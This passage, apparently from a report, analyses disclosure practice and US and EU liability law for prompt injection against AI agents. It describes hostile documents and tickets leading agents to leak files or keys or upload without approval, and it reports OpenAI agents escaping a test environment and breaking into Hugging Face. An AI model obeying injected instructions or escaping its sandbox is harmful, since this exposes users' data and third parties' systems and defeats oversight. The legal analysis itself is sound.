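Michael Bargury, who demonstrated the Google Drive attack on ChatGPT, objects to treating every successful prompt injection as a vulnerability. In *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*, a post on his blog mbgsec, he argues that blocking one prompt does little because researchers often find another the same day, so announcing that the problem is "fixed" falsely reassures customers. He regards an agent's exposure to injection as a design choice that trades safety for power, and thinks customers need vivid public demonstrations to judge whether that trade suits them.

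Bargury compares prompt injections to malware. When security companies find a new virus, they share its hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file, so that everyone can block it. They don't privately report the virus to Microsoft as a flaw in Windows. He would reserve private reports for mistakes in an agent's architecture, which a vendor may have made unknowingly and can correct.

A hash lets defenders recognise a virus without giving anyone a working copy, but this works less well for prompt injections because changing one word of a prompt changes its hash. To share a prompt injection usefully, a researcher would have to publish either the attack itself or a description detailed enough to reproduce it. Publishing either would help attackers more, and defenders less, than publishing a virus's hash.

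Researchers also have reason to report a prompt injection privately and publish it after a fix. A successful prompt often exposes a route that the vendor can close. Superhuman's engineers, for example, treated the theft of emails through Google Forms as an urgent incident and fixed it. If the researcher had published first, customers would have been exposed while the engineers worked. Publishing afterwards lets other vendors look for the same mistake in their own products.

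Bargury could accept most of that, because a badly chosen list of permitted domains is an architectural mistake by his definition. He and the defenders of private reports disagree mainly about attacks that use new wording on a known route. His argument is persuasive for those attacks, because a private report only gives the vendor one more phrase to filter and doesn't help customers. But researchers and vendors often disagree about which kind of attack a report describes. When told that a hostile support ticket could make Cursor's agent leak access keys, the code editor's team called this "a known issue" and recommended connecting only to servers with trusted content. Willison thought this advice was hard to follow, because attackers have so many ways to get text in front of a model.

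### How deadlines work

A disclosure deadline stops a vendor from using private reporting to delay indefinitely. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, made 90 days the best-known standard. If the vendor patches in time, the team normally waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so users can update. CERT/CC usually allows 45 days.

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, by Arora, Telang and Hao Xu, models how long a vendor should have to patch a vulnerability before it is published. A vendor bears only part of the loss when attackers harm its customers, so it has too little reason to patch quickly, and the threat of publication gives it more. Immediate publication exposes customers before a patch can exist, while permanent secrecy removes the pressure on the vendor, so the best deadline in the model falls between the two.

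The best disclosure period depends on how long a fix takes, which varies greatly among AI products. A vendor can remove an address from a list on its own servers in an afternoon, so 90 days would be generous. Retraining a model or redesigning how tools share data could take much longer, although the vendor could switch off the risky feature in the meantime. Google patched Antigravity's Secure Mode 53 days after Pillar Security's report. Aim Security waited about five months before publishing EchoLeak.

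A disclosure deadline matters little once a vendor has called the behaviour intended, because the researcher is no longer waiting for a fix. Mindgard published six days after its first report, while Google was still reconsidering. If the vendor has documented the general risk, it can also say that publication reveals nothing new.

AI companies now impose such waits on others. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers flaws that its models find in other people's software, while a separate policy covers outside reports about its own products. By 22 May 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects and knew of 97 patches. Many of the reports were probably recent, so the proportion patched should rise. But a small volunteer project cannot work through reports as fast as a model can write them. The CVE Program's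 *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* describes a trial role for AI companies that find flaws at a scale the existing process was not designed to handle.

### Legal protection and the reporting of AI flaws

Researchers who test a vendor's product without permission may break its terms of service and, in the United States, risk a claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. In 2022 the Department of Justice told prosecutors not to bring charges under that law for good-faith security research. A company can still sue or close the researcher's account. Losing the account can end a project on a hosted model, because the researcher has no other copy to test.

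A safe harbour is a vendor's promise not to take legal action against people who follow its rules. Many bug bounties include one, but it may cover only research within the programme's scope. A researcher studying prompt injection often cannot tell in advance whether the vendor will consider the result in scope.

Shayne Longpre and colleagues tried to remove that uncertainty in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). They proposed a standard form for reporting AI flaws, and rules of conduct for the people who report them. They asked vendors to run broad disclosure programmes with legal protection for researchers, so that researchers would not have to decide first whether a flaw concerned security or safety. They also wanted a shared centre to pass reports to every company affected. This would help with prompt injection, because the same attack may work on several vendors' models and a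 report to one leaves the others' customers exposed.

By December 2026, vendors and others had adopted parts of this. HackerOne published a voluntary standard safe harbour for good-faith AI research in January 2026. The bounties that OpenAI and Google opened for AI products partly provide the broader scope, though Anthropic still handles model safety separately. The vendors' programmes have no shared centre, so someone who finds an attack that works on four companies' agents has to report it four times, under four definitions of what counts. Apart from whatever European law requires vendors to report, each company decides what to tell its customers.

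## When a written warning is enough in American law

Suppose the accountant sues the vendor over the stolen file, and the vendor replies that it had described the danger on its help page. In an American court, this reply could defeat a claim that the warning was inadequate but have little effect on a claim that the assistant was unsafe regardless of the warning. The vendor might also argue that she agreed to bear the loss when she accepted its terms. A court would decide these points separately.

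It is also unclear which body of law applies. In an undated note on prompt injection, the law firm Foley wrote that a company that fails to test for such attacks might be liable for negligence, under product liability law, or under laws that do not exist yet. Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care, while product liability concerns defective products. Both are mostly state law made by judges. In product liability cases, many judges draw on the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, a summary published in 1998 by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. The Restatement is not binding unless a court adopts it.

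### The duty to warn

The duty to warn is the obligation to tell users about a product's foreseeable dangers. Under section 2(c) of the Restatement, a product is defective if reasonable instructions or warnings could have reduced a foreseeable risk and leaving them out made the product not reasonably safe. A vendor with a help page about prompt injection can hardly claim that it did not foresee the attack, but it may claim that users already knew about the risk.

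Sellers don't have to warn of obvious or generally known dangers, such as the sharpness of a knife. Whether a danger is obvious depends on what the product's likely users know, not on what security researchers know. An instruction in type too small to read is not obvious, and in an experiment by Li and colleagues, few participants noticed that an attacker had compromised their agent. A vendor would also have trouble arguing that a danger is obvious after writing a long help page about it.

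The vendor has a better argument against professionals. In *Johnson v. American Standard* (2008), a certified air-conditioning technician sued a manufacturer for not warning him that heating the refrigerant in its equipment can produce a toxic gas. The Supreme Court of California held that the company had no duty to warn him, since people with his training should have known of the danger. This is the sophisticated user defence, and it can succeed even if the particular user did not know. A developer who builds on MCP might well count as sophisticated. Cowork's users mostly would not, since Anthropic offered the product to "anyone—not just developers".

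A supplier can sometimes rely on a knowledgeable business customer to pass a warning on. In *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), an asbestos case, the California Supreme Court held that the supplier must actually and reasonably rely on the customer to do so. OX Security's list of products with the same vulnerability would help a plaintiff argue that a protocol's maker could no longer reasonably rely on developers to pass its warning on.

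A vendor that gave a warning can still lose if the warning was inadequate. The Restatement advises courts to consider whether users could understand the content, how forcefully the seller expressed it, and who the expected users were. Anthropic's launch announcement for Cowork mentioned attackers altering "Claude's plans" but did not tell users that a stranger could get their files, so it might do badly on content. Microsoft's Windows warning would do better because it named data theft and malware.

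The accountant would normally also have to show that a better warning would have changed what she did, although some states presume that users follow adequate warnings. If she never opened the help page, clearer wording there would not have helped her, so she would have to argue that the vendor should have warned her inside the app when she connected her files.

A researcher's report of a weakness can add to the vendor's duties. Under section 10 of the Restatement, a seller who learns of a substantial danger after the sale may have to warn existing users. This duty depends partly on whether the seller can identify and reach them. The vendor of an online assistant has an account for every user, while a car maker may struggle to find the third owner of an old car. If someone had reported the weakness a month before the theft, the accountant's lawyers would want to see the report and the vendor's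 triage notes.

### Why a warning does not replace a safer design

American law used to give warnings more weight. Under the American Law Institute's previous Restatement, from 1965, a seller could assume that users would read and follow a warning, and a product was not defective if following the warning made it safe to use.

The 1998 Restatement abandoned that assumption. Comment l to section 2 says that warnings are not "a substitute for the provision of a reasonably safe design". Under the comment, a seller who can reasonably design a risk out of a product should generally do so rather than give a warning that leaves "a significant residuum" of risk, because warnings may not reach users, and users may be inattentive or have too little motivation to follow them.

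The Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability gives the example of a garbage truck with a warning in large red letters to keep hands and feet away from the compactor. A worker loses his balance while jumping onto the moving truck, and the compactor severs his foot. He can still try to prove that the truck needed a guard, because no warning could stop him from slipping.

The Supreme Court of Texas adopted comment l in *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998). A mechanic had tried to fit a 16-inch tyre on a 16.5-inch wheel, and the tyre exploded. The tyre had a label warning against mounting it on a wheel of that size, with a picture of a worker thrown into the air. The court still upheld the verdict against the manufacturer because the jury had evidence that a safer design was available.

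Comment l also protects vendors, since an adequate warning is normally enough when no safer design is reasonably possible. In the accountant's case, a warning should be enough for the risk that a hostile document will sometimes fool the model, which nobody can fully prevent. It would not be enough for software that lets a fooled model open an unrelated file and contact an unknown address, if the vendor could reasonably have stopped either step.

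### Weighing the cost of a safer design

In law, a product has a design defect if its design is unreasonably unsafe, even if the maker built it exactly as planned. Under section 2(b), the plaintiff must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. Courts usually decide whether an alternative is reasonable by using the risk-utility test, which compares the harm the alternative would prevent with its cost and any loss of usefulness.

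In an invented example, prompt injection costs an assistant's users an expected $400,000 a year. A one-off design change costing $200,000 would prevent 80% of those losses. In its first year the change would prevent

0.80 × $400,000 = $320,000,

which is $120,000 more than it costs. Now suppose the vendor relies on a warning that protects 7.5% of users, the invented figure used earlier for a help page, and that losses fall by the same share.

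| Vendor's choice | Losses prevented each year | Losses remaining each year |
|---|---|---|
| Warning only | $30,000 | $370,000 |
| Design change only | $320,000 | $80,000 |
| Both | $326,000 | $74,000 |

Once the warning is in place, the design change prevents another $296,000 in losses, so it is still worth making. The change would fail to pay for itself within a year only if the warning alone prevented more than 37.5% of the losses.

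The vendor's best reply is that the change would make the assistant less useful. Suppose it stops the assistant from doing work that users value at $150,000 a year. The first-year cost rises to $350,000, more than the $320,000 in harm the change prevents. Over three years, however, the change costs $200,000 + 3 × $150,000 = $650,000 and prevents $960,000 in harm. The two sides would therefore argue about the period as well as the amounts. If the lost work were worth more than $320,000 a year, the change would never be worthwhile.

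Nobody outside the vendor is likely to have such figures, and many users never learn that an agent leaked their files. California's rule on the burden of proof could therefore decide a case. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once a plaintiff shows that the design caused her injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

Vulnerability reports can provide evidence of an alternative design. Federal courts generally exclude a later repair as proof that the original product was defective, but they may admit it if the maker denies the repair was feasible. A court could admit Anthropic's rule that Cowork uploads must use the user's own account on that basis. A plaintiff might not need the rule as evidence, because Johann Rehberger had already proposed such a restriction in October 2025, before Cowork existed.

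Vendors can cite *Linegar v. Armour of America* (1990). A Missouri state trooper died when a bullet struck his side, which his protective vest did not cover. Wraparound vests were available, but a federal appeals court threw out his family's award, reasoning that a manufacturer does not have to sell only the safest version of its product. Some buyers preferred a vest that was easier to move in, much as some users prefer an agent that does not keep asking for approval. But anyone could see which parts of the body the vest left uncovered, while an accountant cannot tell by looking at her AI assistant which addresses it can contact.

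### Whether the user agreed to bear the loss

A contract can make users bear the cost of a risk that a warning only tells them about. Users of Netscape's free program SmartDownload sued the company, alleging that the program secretly reported which files they downloaded. Netscape replied that its licence required arbitration. The users had clicked a download button, but they would have seen the invitation to review the licence only if they had scrolled further down the page. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), a federal appeals court held that they had not agreed to the licence, because a reasonably careful user would not have noticed it.

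*Specht* gives the accountant limited help against a vendor's terms, but more against a help page. Vendors now usually ask people to click a button accepting the terms, and courts generally enforce terms that the sign-up screen clearly presents, even if nobody reads them. The "Your responsibility" passage on Cowork's help page binds a user as a contract only if she agreed to it, for example through terms that incorporate the page, though it may still count as a warning if she didn't.

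If the accountant accepted a cap on liability, it will probably hold for an ordinary business loss. Under section 18 of the Restatement, sellers of new products cannot use such terms against personal injury claims, but she has lost only data and money. State law sets other limits. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the Supreme Court of California held that a contract cannot cap damages for wilful wrongdoing. A vendor that left a documented weakness in place would argue that it had weighed the risk and intended no harm, and that argument would often succeed.

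The accountant's clients never accepted the vendor's terms, so the cap would not bind a client whose tax records were in the stolen file. That client could try to sue the vendor, the accountant or both.

### Disclosures and advertising

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive or unfair practices even if no customer sues. A company deceives people if it says or leaves out something important in a way likely to mislead reasonable consumers. If an advertising claim would mislead without a qualification, the FTC expects the qualification to be "clear and conspicuous". Its guidance on online advertising, *.com Disclosures* (2013), advised companies to put such information close to the claim, make it noticeable, use plain language and not leave it to the terms of use. A disclosure cannot make a false claim acceptable.

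The FTC applied this approach to Sears in 2009. The retailer had offered customers $10 to install software that it said would track their "online browsing". The software also collected details from secure pages, including bank statements and prescription records. Sears disclosed this at about the 75th line of a long licence agreement, and the FTC alleged that the disclosure was not enough. Sears settled, so no court ruled on the question.

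An AI vendor runs a similar risk if it advertises an agent for sorting expenses and reveals only on a help page that users should keep financial documents away from it. The FTC could also call a practice unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. The research on how rarely people notice a compromised agent would make it hard for a vendor to argue that users could have avoided the harm by watching for suspicious behaviour. Consumers cannot sue under the FTC Act, but many states have similar laws that let them sue.

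*Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission sent Anthropic a civil investigative demand in October 2026, seeking material on consumer protection, privacy, data protection, and product safety and security. Such a demand compels a company to provide information but does not accuse it of wrongdoing.

In the Canadian case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could apply for a bereavement discount after buying his ticket. The chatbot linked to a page with the correct rule, which required him to apply before travelling. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay him about C$812, including interest and fees. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the airline's website against another.

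The decision does not bind American courts, and it concerned a false statement rather than a weak warning. It would be most relevant where a vendor promised protection in its announcement and withdrew that promise on its help page. PromptArmor's demonstration raises a similar problem, because Cowork uploaded a confidential file without asking for approval, although Anthropic had promised in its announcement that it would ask.

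### Obstacles to recovering the money

The accountant might recover nothing even with a good argument about the warning and the design. One obstacle is that product liability law applies only to products. The Restatement's definition covers tangible goods and things distributed in a similar way, such as electricity, but not services. An online assistant isn't clearly a product or a service.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of the chatbot app Character.AI after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas in its conversations. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling. In June 2025, a New York trial judge in *Nazario v. ByteDance* also let product liability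 claims over the design of TikTok and Instagram proceed. But in *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a federal appeals court held that an algorithm used in bail decisions was not a product under New Jersey law.

The distinction in *Garcia* between design and content would suit the accountant's case fairly well. A missing approval step or an open network connection is part of the assistant's design, though a summary that an attacker had slanted looks more like content. She could also sue for negligence, which does not require the assistant to be a product.

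The economic loss rule may block both claims. Under this rule, people who have suffered only financial loss, with no injury or damage to other property, generally have to rely on their contract. In her case, a contract claim would be subject to the liability cap. Courts disagree about how the rule applies to stolen data. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), thieves took the personal details of about 62,000 employees from a Pittsburgh hospital group and used them to file false tax returns. The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania let the employees sue for negligence, because the employer's duty to protect the data did not come from a contract.

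The vendor can also blame the thief. Someone else's crime often relieves an earlier careless party of liability, but usually not when the risk of that crime is what made the conduct careless. A hotel that fits broken locks cannot escape liability for a theft just because a burglar committed it. The help page could hurt the vendor here because it shows that the vendor expected thieves to send instructions to its agent. The accountant's own conduct could still reduce her award. If a jury put her loss at $50,000 and found her 30% responsible, she would get $35,000 in most states, before any cap.

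### The lawsuits over the Hugging Face attack

Two California lawsuits pending in December 2026 concern AI agents' conduct, but neither raises the question of whether a warning in a vendor's documentation is enough. Both arose after agents in an OpenAI security evaluation escaped their test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No outsider had tricked the agents with a prompt injection, and the victim was another company, not a customer who had received a warning.

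Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, was the first to sue OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack, Lotz (2026) reported on 29 September in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. LASST alleges that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that LASST argues OpenAI broke California's computer crime law by causing its agents to enter Hugging Face's systems without permission. LASST brought the claim under the state's unfair competition law and seeks court orders rather than damages.

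LASST first has to show that it suffered an injury of its own. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators and the public about the attack. If the court decides that those hours do not count as an injury, it may never decide who is responsible. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

LASST also relies on section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, in force since January 2026. It bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The accountant could use this rule too, but the vendor could still argue that the thief caused the loss, that the attack was unforeseeable or that she was careless.

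California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed the second suit on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports his allegations that OpenAI became a public nuisance by knowingly developing advanced models without necessary safeguards, and that its promises about safety and security were deceptive. He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices he challenges. The deception claim is the closest to the subject of warnings, but it concerns reassuring statements, not whether a warning was adequate.

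*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta also calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit appeared to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. Vendors make much the same argument about prompt injection. The argument may help to show that a problem is hard, but American courts do not treat common practice as a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held the owner of two tugboats liable because the boats lacked weather radios, even though few tug owners supplied them at the time.

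A Florida case may bear more directly on whether an AI system is a product. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the state's June complaint includes claims of negligence and strict liability, which covers defective products and does not require proof of carelessness. The complaint is only an allegation, and the reported claims do not concern a help page about prompt injection.

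### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic has described the legal uncertainty to investors more fully than to its users. On 26 October, before a planned sale of shares, it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which must set out the risks of investing in the company. Almazora reports that Anthropic listed possible claims for product liability, negligence and failure to warn, including claims over harm by autonomous agents, and that it called whether AI systems are products or services an open legal question.

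An earlier, confidential version also discussed agents. Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026) reported that customers and users might bring claims over agents' actions. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*, Anthropic wrote that the liability caps in its contracts might not be "enforceable or adequate" against such claims. It also said it was unclear whether the law would treat AI systems like online platforms, which federal law broadly protects from suits over what their users post.

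These statements are not admissions of liability. Companies list unlikely risks partly so that shareholders cannot later claim they were not warned. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors. Still, investors learned that courts might not hold users responsible for everything that Cowork's help page assigns to them.

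FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has not settled the matter either. In September 2026, the Free Press Journal reported, he rejected the idea that agents "break loose" on their own and suggested that the developers or users who instruct them would be liable. But he also asked whether an innocent user should be responsible when a tool behaves unexpectedly, a question that applies to the accountant who asked only for a summary.

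### Bills in Congress

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would answer some of these questions. It would class AI systems as products under federal law. People could sue developers for defective design and, separately, for inadequate warnings, so an adequate warning would still not excuse a defective design. The bill would also restrict contract terms that unreasonably limit a developer's liability. Congress had not passed it by December 2026, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends on 3 January 2027.

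Members of Congress have since proposed narrower measures. On 1 October 2026, Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) described a Hawley bill on attacks by agents as still to come. Later that day, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported that Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy had introduced legislation to make the developers and operators of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking. This legislation would matter most in cases like Hugging Face, where an agent attacks an outsider. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan has proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for people who aren't an AI developer's customers to sue the developer. The act might therefore help the accountant's clients more than the accountant.

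In September, Rozen (2026) reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* that the negotiators were also discussing a broader duty to design safe AI products. If Congress adopted a duty to reduce known risks, a help page that discloses a risk would be evidence that the vendor knew about it. Whether the theft of one accountant's file would count as a "major" risk would depend on the law's wording.

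## What European law requires beyond a warning

The European Union sets security rules that vendors must meet before selling a product, and rules on who pays when a product causes harm. Three laws matter most for agents. The Product Liability Directive covers compensation, the Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of software and devices, and the AI Act regulates AI systems mainly according to their use.

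In an invented example, a vendor releases a file organiser called Deskhelp in January 2028, when the relevant parts of all three laws should apply. Users download it to their own computers, and it relies on a model that the vendor runs on its servers. By default, it can read, change and delete anything in the user's Documents folder and contact any internet address. The vendor's help page warns that hidden text in a document could make Deskhelp leak or delete files, and advises users to keep backups and store sensitive files elsewhere. Two users then open hostile documents. Deskhelp leaks an accountant's client file to a thief and deletes a student's family photos.

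### When the new liability rules apply

Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer must compensate people for damage from a defective product even if it took reasonable care. The directive applies to products released on or after 9 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December 2026", which the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected to "after 8 December 2026". A 1985 law still covers older products.

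A substantial update can bring an older product under the new rules. Unless product safety law sets another threshold, an update counts as substantial only if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the maker's first risk assessment did not foresee, and also changes or increases the danger. A chatbot released in 2025 might come under the new rules if its vendor later let it delete files on the user's computer.

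A directive takes effect through national laws, which all 27 member states had to pass by 9 December 2026. In August, the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as the three that had finished. Twelve others had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no known progress. According to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), Germany's parliament passed its law in October, bringing the total to at least four.

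Other member states were running late. In November, a Swedish parliamentary committee backed a bill that would take effect only on 1 January 2027 (Sveriges riksdag, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*, 2026). Austria's government had not put a bill before parliament by 4 December (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). If a state misses the deadline, an injured person generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company, but courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can.

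### How courts will judge a defect

Recital 13 of the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) treats software as a product even when people use it over the internet and pay by subscription. Recitals are numbered explanations at the start of a directive that help courts interpret its articles. The accountant would therefore avoid the American argument over whether an online assistant is a product or a service. However, information is not a product, so a vendor could argue that the directive does not cover a summary slanted by an attacker.

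Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person "is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. Courts must apply the expectations of the public at large, not those of the particular user. They must consider all the circumstances, including the product's design and instructions, its foreseeable uses, the needs of its intended users and the relevant cybersecurity requirements. They must also consider the likely effects of other products connected to it. This last factor would matter in a case like Claude Desktop Extensions, where the danger came from combining a calendar with a tool that runs commands.

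Under Recital 31, a court should consider how the vendor presents the product, but a warning is not enough "to make an otherwise defective product safe". A manufacturer cannot escape liability by listing every conceivable side effect.

The word "otherwise" leaves vendors room to argue that a disclosed risk is not a defect. Deskhelp's vendor could argue that the public doesn't expect a language model to resist every hostile instruction, and that the help page merely describes the risk that remains. This argument is reasonable when applied to the model being fooled but much weaker when applied to the default settings, because someone who installs a file organiser can reasonably expect it to ask her before it follows instructions in a stranger's document to delete her photos. The student would still need to show more than that a rival product asks first, since the existence of a better product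 does not by itself prove a defect.

The vendor could not easily rely on permission prompts instead. Under Recital 31, a product's foreseeable use includes lapses of concentration. If a vendor has seen testers approve dangerous commands after dozens of prompts, it would struggle to argue that it could not foresee a customer making the same mistake.

The help page could also hurt the vendor's defence. A manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge at the time. A vendor that described the weakness on its own website can hardly prove that. Nor does it help to say that nobody knows how to fix prompt injection, because this defence concerns defects that nobody could discover, not defects that nobody could repair. (Finland's draft law does not offer the defence at all, according to the law firm Covington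 (2025), which updated its survey in August 2026.)

Manufacturers can normally escape liability if the defect arose after the product's release. They lose this defence if the product is still under their control and the defect comes from an update or from the lack of an update needed for safety. Software remains under the manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. The directive does not itself oblige anyone to issue updates, but a vendor that stops issuing them may have to pay for the damage that follows.

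### Who pays when others contributed

The thief's role in writing the hostile document does not reduce the vendor's liability. Under Recital 55, which covers nearly the same situation, a manufacturer whose product is defective because of a security weakness remains fully liable to the victim even if somebody else exploited that weakness. An American vendor has more room to argue about the criminal's role.

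The user's own carelessness can reduce or eliminate the award. The EU's example is someone who negligently fails to install an update that would have prevented the damage. A vendor might try to extend this to someone who ignored a help page, so a warning could still reduce what it owes. National courts would have to decide whether ignoring the page was negligent, and a user who never had a good reason to open it has a decent argument that it wasn't.

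Contract terms cannot limit the injured person's compensation. Suppose a specialist charges the student €900 to recover her photos, and a court finds her 20% at fault for not installing an update. She would get €720, even if Deskhelp's terms capped the vendor's liability at €60.

When a manufacturer builds someone else's defective component into a product, the victim can claim the whole loss from either company. Free, open-source software that nobody supplies commercially is an exception. A company that uses it in a commercial product is liable for its defects, but the volunteers who wrote it are not. In the dispute over MCP, this would probably make the developer of a commercial application the easier party to sue, regardless of the merits of the protocol's design.

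A manufacturer becomes responsible for an add-on if it supplies the add-on or presents it as part of the product, but not merely because its product can work with the add-on or because it recommends certain brands. Deskhelp's vendor could therefore deny responsibility more easily for an extension that a user found elsewhere than for one it offered in its own marketplace.

### Losses that the directive does not cover

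The accountant would probably recover nothing for the stolen file under the directive, however defective Deskhelp was. Only people can claim, not companies, and only for certain losses:

- death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, unless people use it exclusively for work
- destruction or corruption of data that nobody uses for work

The thief copied the file and left the original intact, so no data was destroyed. Even if Deskhelp had deleted the file, the loss would not be covered, because the accountant used the file for work and any professional use excludes data. This rule is stricter than the one for property, which covers a laptop that she uses both at work and at home. Recital 20 distinguishes destroying data from leaking it, and recital 24 excludes claims based only on financial loss or a breach of privacy.

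The directive therefore does not cover data exfiltration, the most common harm from prompt injection, or money that a hijacked agent sends to a thief. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) says that companies selling agents under their own brand will be liable for harm to people but not for lost money.

Other laws may fill part of the gap. The accountant can still sue for breach of contract or negligence under national law. Her clients may be able to claim compensation under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, if a company has mishandled their personal data. They might claim against her as well as the vendor, because she chose to give Deskhelp access to their records.

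The student is in a much better position because her photos were private data, so she can claim the cost of restoring them from the first euro. If she had followed the advice to keep a backup, she might have had no financial loss to claim. National law determines whether she could also recover something for distress.

She would still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. If her claim is plausible, the court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, which might include Deskhelp's activity logs and any researcher's report that the vendor closed as "intended behaviour". If the vendor refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and she shows that the defect or link is likely. She does not have to explain how the model works. The vendor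 may try to rebut either presumption.

### Security requirements before release

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) applies to hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. Unlike CISA's voluntary principle of secure by design, the act is binding, with fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. As a regulation, it needs no national law to take effect. The duty to report attacks started on 11 September 2026, and most of the act's duties start on 11 December 2027.

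ds.dk's *Essential cybersecurity requirements and definitions* (2025) reproduces the main requirements. A manufacturer must assess the product's risks and, where applicable, release it "without known exploitable vulnerabilities" and with a secure default configuration. A manufacturer and a business customer can agree on different defaults for a tailor-made product, but Deskhelp's vendor cannot obtain that exception by adding a sentence to its consumer terms. The manufacturer must also limit the ways an attacker can get in, protect the confidentiality of data and reduce the damage from a successful attack.

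The ban on selling products with known exploitable vulnerabilities is the hardest requirement to apply to prompt injection. A vulnerability is exploitable if an attacker could use it effectively in practice, and Deskhelp's help page is good evidence that the vendor knew attackers could use prompt injection this way. The strictest reading would make it illegal to sell any agent that reads strangers' documents, but that reading seems unlikely to prevail because manufacturers only have to provide security appropriate to the risks.

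A more workable reading would focus on how a fooled model can cause harm. Deskhelp's vendor cannot make the model immune, but it can require approval before deletion and block unfamiliar addresses until the user permits them. Leaving both actions unrestricted by default would be hard to defend, even if the help page describes them. It also wouldn't matter much that the vendor's security team classified the behaviour as intended. The act defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit, and a deliberate design choice can be a weakness.

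Manufacturers must tell users about known or foreseeable circumstances that could create significant cybersecurity risks, and explain how to use the product securely. The vendor therefore needs the help page, or something like it, to comply with the act, but must also meet the design requirements.

Once the product is on sale, the manufacturer must deal with vulnerabilities without delay and provide free security updates. The support period is normally at least five years, or less if people will not use the product that long. The manufacturer must also have a coordinated disclosure policy, give researchers a contact address and publish details of vulnerabilities it has fixed, although it can delay publication for good security reasons. Several AI vendors have treated disclosure after a fix as optional, but it becomes a legal duty for products within the act.

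### Reporting attacks and the limits for cloud services

A manufacturer that learns attackers are actively exploiting a vulnerability must notify a national cybersecurity team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The timetable is short:

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after learning of the exploitation |
| Fuller notification | 72 hours after learning of it |
| Final report | 14 days after a fix or other protective measure is available |

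Manufacturers must also report severe security incidents and tell affected users what happened and what they can do about it. These duties cover products sold before the main requirements take effect, so they already apply to desktop agents.

This duty applies only when the manufacturer has reliable evidence that a malicious person exploited the weakness without the system owner's permission. A researcher's demonstration does not trigger it, so PromptArmor's test on Cowork would not have counted. The theft of the accountant's file would count once Deskhelp's vendor had reliable evidence of it, and a warning on the help page would not excuse the vendor from reporting it. A bigger problem is that users don't notice many such thefts, and the vendor's logs show only what looks like an ordinary upload.

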